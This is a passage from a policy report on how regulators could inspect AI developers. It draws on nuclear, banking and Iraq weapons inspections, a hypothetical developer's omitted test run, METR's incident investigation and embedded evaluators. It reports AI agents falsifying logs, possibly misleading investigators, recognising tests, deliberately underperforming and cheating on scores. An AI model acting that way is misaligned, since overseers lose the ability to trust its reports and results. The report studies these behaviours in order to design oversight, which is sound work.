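To check the new set, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Like comparing Northfield's list with the scheduler, this check starts from a record other than the transcripts. It was not fully independent, because OpenAI had supplied the messages as well as the transcripts. METR also found that many transcripts were missing small parts,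 so it estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The larger set of records changed the investigators' understanding as well as their totals. They had thought one recurring word named a phase of a joint project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the log to show something other than what happened. The examples METR found were small and obvious experiments, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. Drug inspectors worry about people altering records, and AI inspectors now also have to worry about the system under test doing so. AI inspectors should give more weight to logs that a model could not reach, such as a cloud provider's, than to logs from inside the test environment.

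Most transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR says it could not rule out that the agents misled it deliberately. The investigation therefore only partly met the condition that a reader recognises a defect when they see it.

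METR's investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

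OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover, which excluded similar message boards that agents had used during training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

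OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR states that it knows of no important redaction that the report does not mention. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The AI Office would be freer because Article 91 lets officials choose the dates and questions, but they would still depend on OpenAI to find the files.

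## Interviewing staff and observing tests

Test records can show that someone at Northfield changed 3 scores, but they may not show why or on whose instructions. To find out, officials have to ask the people involved. Officials can also watch the team run a test, repeat it themselves, or run one that Northfield has never seen.

### What staff can explain

The scheduler shows that run 5 took place, but the report omits it. One engineer might say the team treated it as a trial, another might say nobody finished scoring it, and a third might say a manager told them to leave it out. Officials could check the first explanation against the label on the job, the second against the score file, and the third against the manager's messages.

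Interviews can also reveal whether staff follow a written procedure. Suppose Northfield requires a second person to approve every changed score, and the files contain a second name each time. The files would look the same whether or not that person had read the transcripts, but he might tell officials that he approves whatever the engineer sends him without opening them.

Homewood and colleagues list separate interviews with senior executives, the managers who run particular processes, and the staff who do the work. At Northfield, an executive could explain who accepted the model's risks and what that person knew at the time. The head of testing could explain how the team decides which runs count, and the engineer could explain what she did with the 3 scores. The scheduler's administrator has no stake in the result and may know what else the team ran. If the executive says the report covers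 every run and the engineer describes run 5, either the executive is misleading officials or nobody told the executive about that run. The second explanation is less sinister but still shows a serious weakness in how Northfield makes decisions.

### Preparing the questions

UN inspectors in Iraq had long experience of interviewing technical staff whose superiors might not want them to talk. They began looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991, while the IAEA handled nuclear inspections. In 1995 the head of Iraq's military industries defected, and Iraq admitted that it had concealed some activities. Inspectors then put more emphasis on interviewing scientists and officials and developed procedures for doing so, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that carried out the last inspections,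 from November 2002 to March 2003.

UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* acknowledges that some of the interviews went badly. Inspectors often asked vague questions, hoping for a lead, and this did not work. UNMOVIC concluded that interviewers need detailed knowledge of the subject and a plan for who will ask which question, and when. Officials at Northfield could base that plan on the records they had already examined.

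| Vague question | Question drawn from the records |
|---|---|
| Did you report all the relevant runs? | The scheduler lists a run with ten times the usual computing budget. Who started it, and who read the results? |
| How do you handle disputed scores? | You changed 3 successes to failures. What made you reopen those transcripts? |
| Why did you discard run 4? | The server log shows crashes in 5 of the 40 attempts. Why did you discard the other 35? |

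Officials should ask the engineer for her own account before showing her the scheduler entry, so that she can't fit her account to it. They should also interview people separately and close together in time, so that nobody can pass the questions on. Small differences between the accounts are normal, but identical wording may be a sign of rehearsal.

Interviewers can misunderstand answers too. When UN inspectors compared notes after interviews, they found that they had interpreted the same answers very differently, and some of the audio recordings were unintelligible. Translation caused some of these problems, but technical shorthand could cause similar misunderstandings at an AI developer. An engineer who says that an attempt "failed" may mean either that the model did not solve the task or that the server crashed. Officials can avoid some of these mistakes by reading the main answers back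 to the interviewee before the interview ends.

### Checking what people say

Auditors sometimes break the PCAOB's rule against relying on inquiry alone. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* gives "only performing inquiries" as an example of auditors' inadequate responses to fraud risk.

The UN's investigation of the nerve agent VX shows how interviews can add to other evidence. Purchasing data showed that Iraq had acquired large quantities of the chemicals needed to make VX, and former suppliers helped confirm this. Interviews with Iraqi scientists and technicians then helped inspectors identify gaps in Iraq's declarations. Inspectors also found some documents, learned about weapons from defectors, and detected breakdown products of VX in samples. UNMOVIC concluded that only such methods combined with on-site inspection could produce indisputable evidence.

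If Northfield's engineer said that her manager had told her to drop run 5, officials would need corroboration before making a finding against the manager. They would look for a message giving that instruction or ask others who had attended the same meeting. If they found nothing, they could still establish from the scheduler that Northfield had left the run out, but not who had made the decision.

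### Minders, recordings and company lawyers

UN Security Council Resolution 1441 allowed inspectors to interview Iraqis in private, but few of the people they asked agreed. A joint statement of 25 January 2003, published by the IAEA (2003), reports that two people refused to speak to UNMOVIC without a witness, so it did not interview them. The IAEA interviewed another person with an Iraqi official present after that person refused to speak in private. By 28 January, UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and had held none, according to another IAEA statement.

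Reuters reported in February that inspectors believed government "minders" and tape recorders were inhibiting scientists who might have had important information. By then, Iraq had agreed to private interviews after pressure from the UN. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* describes a later one with a senior scientist that lasted about four hours. On 7 March, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked had accepted its terms, 7 of them in the previous week. In his remarks, reproduced on the website Al-Bab, he said the interviews were useful but that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, even with no official in the room.

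Resolution 1441 also let inspectors take scientists and their families abroad, and TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported a plan to hold interviews in Cyprus. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, first wanted assurances that the scientists could get asylum or return home safely, according to Gulf News. Inspections ended on 18 March, shortly before the war began.

A scientist's refusal to be interviewed alone was poor evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. UNMOVIC later judged that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 was accurate. But some scientists had withheld information. In 2004, after the government had fallen, they told American-led investigators that Iraq had destroyed biological agent at a site it had never declared. Officials at Northfield should therefore be slow to infer guilt from an engineer's request to have someone with her in an interview,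 or honesty from her willingness to be interviewed alone.

The comparison with Iraq is limited, because an engineer at an AI developer may fear for her job or her shares, but not for her life. Still, a company lawyer who sits in on her interview can tell management everything she says. The lawyer acts for Northfield and has a reason to prefer short answers, since evidence that a company knew of a danger and did nothing may help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. But the lawyer can also stop unfair questions, correct a misunderstanding, and assure the engineer that her confidentiality agreement does not prevent her from answering.

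A lawyer who represents only the engineer could do most of those useful things without reporting to her managers. If a company lawyer attends anyway, officials should note it and consider how the lawyer's presence might affect her answers. "My manager told me to drop the run" is more persuasive when she says it in front of Northfield's lawyer, because she has a reason not to, while "Nobody told me to" is less persuasive, because she might say it there whether or not it was true.

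### Protecting people who talk

Homewood and colleagues write that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation from managers or coworkers, believe that speaking up will change nothing, worry about breaching a contract, or want to protect their pay. One experiment cited in the paper found that people can become dishonest as a group when they share a reward. A model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward.

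Homewood and colleagues suggest remedies including anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection and clear guidance on what confidentiality agreements cover. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for non-compliance, but these could backfire if staff earned the bonus by keeping quiet about a breach.

Officials can make individuals stand out less by interviewing everyone on the testing team for about the same length of time. But if only two people knew about run 5, Northfield could easily guess who had mentioned it, even if the officials named no one. In that case, the officials can use the interview to learn where to look, then cite the scheduler entry in their report instead of the engineer.

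### Three designs for a review

Homewood and colleagues propose three designs for a voluntary review of whether a developer follows its safety framework.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with subject experts |
| Evidence | Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | All sources, including walkthroughs and the reviewer's own tests |
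| Standard | The framework's own wording | A light set of specific controls | A full set of specific controls |
| If the developer falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until it complies in key areas |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Timing | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

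Interviews with senior executives count as a structural source in this scheme, so a minimalist review could question the people who approved Northfield's report without meeting anyone who had run a test. Staff interviews begin at the middle level, and reviewers test models only at the highest level.

The controls give interviewers something specific to ask about. In one example, the developer assigns two employees to monitor whether its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. It also holds a meeting about the case after each release. A reviewer can ask the two employees separately what they discussed at the last meeting, then compare their answers with the minutes. Homewood and colleagues propose these designs but do not report a trial of them.

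AI investigations have so far made limited use of interviews. METR's investigators spoke with some OpenAI staff but drew mainly on transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation requires the ability to interview staff, run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. Running the models and reproducing their behaviour would let investigators test an explanation instead of just asking whether it is right.

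### Watching a test, repeating it and running another

Each way of checking a test answers a different question.

| | What officials could learn | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Watch Northfield run its 40 tasks | How the team sets up, scores and approves a run | Whether it works the same way when nobody is watching |
| Repeat the 40 tasks themselves | Whether they get a score close to 15% | Whether the model could do more on other tasks |
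| Run tasks of their own | Whether the model can do things Northfield did not test | Whether the reported 15% was true |

Observing tests is most useful as a walkthrough, with the reviewer noting who is responsible for each step. At Northfield, the walkthrough would start with the choice of model version and end with the figure in the report. Officials could pause at any step and ask what else the team might have chosen. For example, if the settings menu contained a saved option for ten times the computing budget, they could ask who had used it. They could also ask staff to act out their response to an emergency, such as a model getting out of its test environment.

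Officials who bring their own tasks have to keep them secret and make sure they can be solved. They can have a person solve every task beforehand and include a few that should be easy for the model. If the model fails those, the test may be broken.

### The right model, tools and time

If Northfield runs a different model in front of officials from the one it released, the score they witness is little evidence of how the released model performs. To check, officials on site can watch staff calculate the digital fingerprints of the weights on the test machine and on the servers customers use. The fingerprints can differ without any deception, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes its fingerprint even if its behaviour hardly changes.

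The version without refusals can't match the released model, because Northfield gave it extra training, so officials would need the training records that connect the two. They could also give both versions a set of harmless programming problems. If the version without refusals did noticeably worse, the extra training might have damaged its abilities, and its hacking score could be too low.

When officials repeat a test, they also need tools and settings at least as good as the developer's. If they used simpler software and the model solved only 4 of the 40 tasks, they might wrongly conclude that Northfield had been cautious. They would do better to reproduce the reported score with Northfield's own set-up first, then change one setting at a time.

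The attempts can easily take longer than a visit. Suppose each attempt takes 6 hours and Northfield can run ten at once. All 40 would then take 24 hours. If each attempt had ten times the computing budget and took ten times as long, all 40 would take ten days.

Officials could instead use the larger budget only on the 34 tasks that the model failed in the reported run. Suppose the larger budget would let it solve 8 of these, in addition to the 6 it originally solved. If officials picked 8 of the 34 at random, they could run them all at once in two and a half days. They would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one success and a 62% chance of seeing two or more. Two would bring the total to 8 out of 40, which is Northfield's threshold for extra safeguards. These figures assume that the model would solve the same tasks each time, which is only roughly true.

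Officials and Northfield should each keep a full copy of the results. UNMOVIC advised splitting a chemical or biological sample where possible, perhaps into four parts: two for outside laboratories, one for Iraq and one in reserve. Officials could similarly have a second team score the transcripts, which would make it harder for Northfield to dispute the result.

### When staff know that someone is watching

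The PCAOB warns that people may change how they work when someone observes them. UN inspectors in Iraq pointed cameras at equipment that could have had both civilian and military uses, and found that Iraq often avoided using that equipment. Staff may also become more careful. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit.

With an official watching, Northfield's engineer would probably follow the written scoring rule and ask a colleague to confirm any change. Officials would learn that the team can apply its procedure, which is worth knowing, but not whether it usually does so.

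Officials could compare the witnessed run with earlier ones. In the reported run, the scoring program recorded 9 successes and the engineer overruled 3. If it records 8 in the witnessed run and she overrules none, her behaviour may have changed, but chance could also explain the difference. If she were equally likely to overrule any of the 17 successes, all 3 overruled ones would fall in the reported run about 12% of the time. Officials should ask her about the difference before drawing a conclusion.

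### When the model recognises a test

An official's presence does not directly affect the model, which receives only the task's text and files. But the task may reveal that it is a test. Research in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Developers also reported that some models had written during a test that the situation looked artificial. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. By early 2026, researchers described such recognition as increasingly common.

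Most of this evidence concerns how models behave rather than how capable they are. Evidence that models fail capability tests on purpose comes mainly from experiments in which researchers gave them a reason to score badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were apparently trying to raise their scores. A regulator therefore has to consider that a score may be too low because the model held back or too high because it cheated.

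Officials can calculate how much a model would have to hold back to change a decision. Let s be the success rate they observe, and r the share of attempts in which the model recognises the test and fails on purpose. If recognition is equally likely on easy and hard tasks, the model's success rate without holding back would be s/(1 − r). Northfield's model solved 15% of its tasks. If it had deliberately failed a quarter of them, its true rate would be 20%, which is the threshold. If the observed rate had been 2%, the model would have had to fail 90% of the tasks on purpose to hide a true rate of 20%.

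When officials watch a test, a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. If the transcript shows that the model broke into the simulated network without cheating, officials know it can do so under those conditions. If the model fails, it might still have succeeded with better tools, more time or a more convincing task, and watching the test in person does not help officials find out.

They can reduce the doubt by making the tasks look more like ordinary work, reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and training it further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. They can also compare its test results with its performance on similar, legitimate work for customers. None of these checks is conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and extra training can teach it new skills as well as reveal those it already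 had.

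## Keeping inspectors on site for long periods

An inspector who works at the company all year can see some of the events that one visiting for a week would have to reconstruct. American nuclear regulators have kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. In autumn 2026, an AI developer began giving outside evaluators desks and access much like its own staff's.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

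The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, began posting resident inspectors to plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Since 2000 it has combined their work with scheduled inspections and figures that operators report.

Operators calculate about 17 performance indicators and send them to the NRC every quarter. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A plant is rated green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. NRC inspectors check samples of the figures against the plant's records.

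Every plant also gets baseline inspections. Specialists from outside the site carry out many of these, on subjects such as fire protection and engineering. The NRC grades the findings with the same four colours, and plants with worse grades get more inspections.

Each site has at least two resident inspectors, and there are more than 100 across the country. They visit the control room, walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read the operator's internal fault reports. Under long-standing NRC policy, a resident normally stays at one site for no more than seven years. In the 2010s, the NRC estimated that it spent roughly 6,000 hours a year inspecting each site, including the work of visiting teams.

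Resident inspectors still miss much of what happens. A reactor can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, but a full-time employee works only about 2,000. Two residents whose shifts never overlapped would be on site less than half the time.

Federal regulations give resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, subject to the same security and radiation precautions. The operator must give them an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

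### Davis-Besse

In 2001, inspections at other American reactors found cracks in the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, the reactor would lose cooling water. That August, the NRC asked operators what they knew about their own nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year.

FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it next refuelled the reactor, in spring 2002. It told the NRC that its staff had inspected the lid during earlier refuelling stops. They had found deposits of boric acid, a chemical dissolved in the cooling water, but FirstEnergy attributed these to leaks from joints above the lid. FirstEnergy did not make clear in its replies how much of the lid the deposits had hidden.

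NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by 31 December. FirstEnergy offered extra precautions, and the NRC agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002 instead, after its staff judged the added risk acceptable. Their calculation dealt with cracked nozzles, because they did not know the lid itself had a problem. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

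In March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle noticed that it had shifted. They cleared away the deposits and found that boric acid had eaten a cavity several inches wide through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold back the pressure. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

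The case is strong evidence for physical inspection. NRC officials had questioned FirstEnergy repeatedly and read its answers closely, but those answers described inspections that had not covered the whole lid. If officials had insisted on a clean lid and an unobstructed view, they could have found the cavity without a theory about corrosion.

But resident inspectors had been at Davis-Besse throughout. They could not easily have seen the cavity, since the lid was covered in insulation and inside a building that people seldom enter while the reactor is running. There were visible signs of it elsewhere, as rust particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors and staff had to keep cleaning boric acid off the air coolers. During the refuelling stop in 2000, plant staff had also photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that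 NRC inspectors had known of some of these signs without recognising how serious they were.

The performance indicators showed no warning signs either. Leakage from an unknown source had risen to about 0.2 gallons a minute, which was still below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute.

An evaluator at Northfield could fail in the same way. She might hear engineers mention a run with ten times the usual computing budget, and see the larger bill, without realising that either mattered. To notice that the report to the AI Office omitted the run, she would have to know what the report contained and that a larger budget can change a score. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access to the clues, but they needed training on boric acid corrosion and a habit of asking where the rust came from.

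### Declared and undeclared activity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had made a different mistake in Iraq. Before 1991, it mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. Its inspectors went to Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year, counted and measured the declared reactor fuel, drawing any samples only from Iraq's own list, and found it in order.

Iraq was meanwhile running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. The UN ordered much more intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

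The earlier inspections had shown whether the declared fuel was still there. To find out whether Iraq had other material, inspectors needed to visit other places and use other information. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their safeguards agreements. More than 140 states have one in force.

Under the protocol, a state has to declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and the purpose of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit a location at 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA then checks the declarations and inspection findings for inconsistencies with satellite images,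 trade data and other sources.

Inspectors don't try to check everything in these broader declarations. A declaration is useful partly because inspectors may find evidence that contradicts it. For example, enriched uranium on the walls of a building would contradict a government's description of it as a warehouse.

### Verifying agreements on AI

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to computing power in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers how governments could check that a rival was obeying rules on large-scale AI development. Inspectors would have to verify the rival's declared uses of AI chips, including any reported test results. They would also have to verify that known data centres had no unexplained use and that the rival had no hidden ones.

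Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance, so if one fails, the others could still work.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Record what each chip computes | Severe security problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the network | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
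| Sensors outside the chips | Measure power use and check that declared work accounts for it | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden sites and activity | Hard for third parties to verify |

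The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it draws on 18 expert interviews rather than trials.

Ansari (2026) rates 20 technical mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and similarly finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and another 4 years to spread them widely enough. Cloud companies' billing records can be used today, but each company sees only its own customers and none sees a developer's private data centre.

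Ansari also argues that verification hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. It doesn't have to stop someone from interfering with a meter, as long as the interference leaves a trace. The IAEA relies on the same principle when it seals a container.

These proposals would not catch Northfield's missing run. Baker and colleagues limit their work to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would use about 2.9 million chip-hours, while all five of Northfield's test runs used 3,800 processor-hours, or roughly 0.1% of that. A system designed to find such large secret training runs could easily miss a secret test. An official looking for unreported tests would still need the company's scheduler and bills, or someone who works there.

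### The proposal for embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent.

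He committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The technical case for entering early is that some dangers arise long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem appeared earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. However, the attack did begin in an internal evaluation, so a test of a model ready for release would have come too late. Risk also depends on a company's procedures,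 such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and an outsider can't discover those by querying the model.

The negotiations were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having the companies' employees watch the evaluators work, which could make staff less willing to talk, much as government minders did in Iraq.

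Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its past evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not want to approve the full text of reports.

### What had happened by December 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees had received office space, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share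 design details, after internal approval, when the reason is strong enough, and that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

Other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic and Accenture had each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, and a partnership of that size makes Faculty's independence harder to establish than METR's.

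Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for future legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomed the AI companies' progress but judged that they were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, largely to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's list of excluded subjects supports part of that criticism, although a company could withhold a model's design and still show evaluators every test.

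### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another METR project shows what outsiders can learn from deep access over several weeks. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was speeding up their development. It received internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before the embedded-evaluator commitment and was separate from it.

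Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate in a system card had been 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An official with only the public report could not have made that comparison. The length of the project may have helped too. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow future progress, and after a one-week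 visit it might have published one of its earlier views.

Readers outside Anthropic could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could help other companies accelerate. METR's earlier pilot at four developers, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. How much a company redacts may therefore depend heavily on whether the subject is commercially valuable.

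### How an evaluator differs from a resident inspector

METR's embedded team and the NRC's residents have similar access to the workplace. They have very different powers.

| | NRC resident inspector | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for being there | Federal regulations | An agreement with Anthropic |
| Who chooses the inspector | The NRC | Anthropic chose METR |
| Employer | The federal government | A non-profit funded by donations |
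| Access | Equivalent to a regular plant employee's | Roughly that of risk-assessment staff, with three excluded subjects |
| Reports to | An NRC regional office | METR |
| Publication | The NRC publishes reports but withholds security details | METR publishes without approval, after redactions in agreed categories |
| Response to a serious problem | The NRC can fine the operator or order a shutdown | METR can make its concerns public |
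| Maximum stay | Normally seven years | None reported |

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but KSL reports that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including in its research and engineering. METR also needs the companies' continued cooperation to do its work, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant can't send away an inspector whose report it dislikes.

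Unlike a resident inspector, METR can publish its own conclusions. It can also publicly object to redactions, without revealing what Anthropic removed. A resident's findings go through the NRC, whose senior officials may weigh them against other concerns, as they did with the date of the Davis-Besse shutdown. But METR's arrangement, as reported, gives no regulator a right to see the unredacted findings. As with the Illinois audits, officials might therefore see only a redacted account of a run like Northfield's run 5.

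### Too few people, or people in the wrong place

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. A simple calculation supports him. If Northfield carried out 600 test runs before a release, with 40 transcripts each, it would have 24,000 transcripts. Six people who each read 20 a day would need 200 working days. They would have to read only a sample of the transcripts or use software for much of the reading.

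A larger team of inspectors would not necessarily look in the right place. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 government examiners were working inside the bank at the time, but that none was stationed in that office.

One response is to have evaluators test particular claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove what a developer says about safety. At Northfield, they could start with the claim that the model solves only 15% of the hacking tasks and look for any run that contradicts it. They would still need some time to explore without a claim to test, because a developer makes no claims about problems it hasn't noticed.

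### Does a long stay breed sympathy?

An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff for years may become friends with them. She might come to see the company's problems from its point of view, or hope to work there one day. She may also stop noticing odd practices because she sees them every day.

The banking precedent that Amodei cites gives some support to this worry. A 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were often too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had stationed at Goldman Sachs, later said she lost her job in 2012 for refusing to soften a critical finding. She had secretly recorded meetings, and in recordings that journalists published in 2014, supervisors discussed how gently to approach the bank. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

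The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the corrosion mainly because they did not understand the signs, and nobody has shown that friendship with plant staff was the cause. The inspector general did criticize the NRC for sparing FirstEnergy money, but that criticism was about the shutdown date, which senior NRC officials decided away from the plant. So keeping regulators at a distance doesn't guarantee that they will be strict.

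Rotation is the usual remedy, but the team loses expertise each time an inspector leaves. If an evaluator needs six months to learn how a developer works, that takes up 7% of a seven-year posting and 25% of a two-year one. AI developers change their tools and teams quickly, so seven years is probably longer than necessary. A regulator could replace half of the team each year, so that newcomers always work with someone who knows the company. A newcomer may question a practice that her colleagues no longer notice, such as letting one engineer overrule scores alone. The regulator could also send outsiders to repeat some of the team's checks, as the NRC does with its visiting specialists.

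Rotating inspectors would do less to reduce an evaluator's dependence on invitations from developers. A new METR employee would have as much reason to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting METR as its investigators had after the Hugging Face attack. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would weaken that reason, especially if a regulator chose the evaluators and the developer could not dismiss them.

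## Weighing cost against assurance

A law that required developers to admit evaluators would also have to settle who pays them and how much scrutiny is enough. Deeper checks take more of the regulator's and the developer's time and expose secrets to more people. No regulator appears to have published the cost of inspecting an AI developer, so the nearest official figures come from other industries.

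### What regulators spend

The AI Office employed more than 140 people before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. It then added 38 staff, Financial Express reported, but it is unclear how many of them work on safety.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million and an hourly rate of $337 for professional work. Less than half of the rate pays the staff who do that work, and the rest covers support and overheads. Each employee does about 1,481 hours of such work a year after leave, training and administration, so the full cost of one employee is nearly $500,000.

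A typical site with two reactors receives 2,012 hours of baseline inspection a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). At $337 an hour, that costs about $678,000. The 2,012 hours include only direct inspection under the baseline programme, which probably explains why the figure is much lower than the commission's earlier estimate of 6,000 hours per site.

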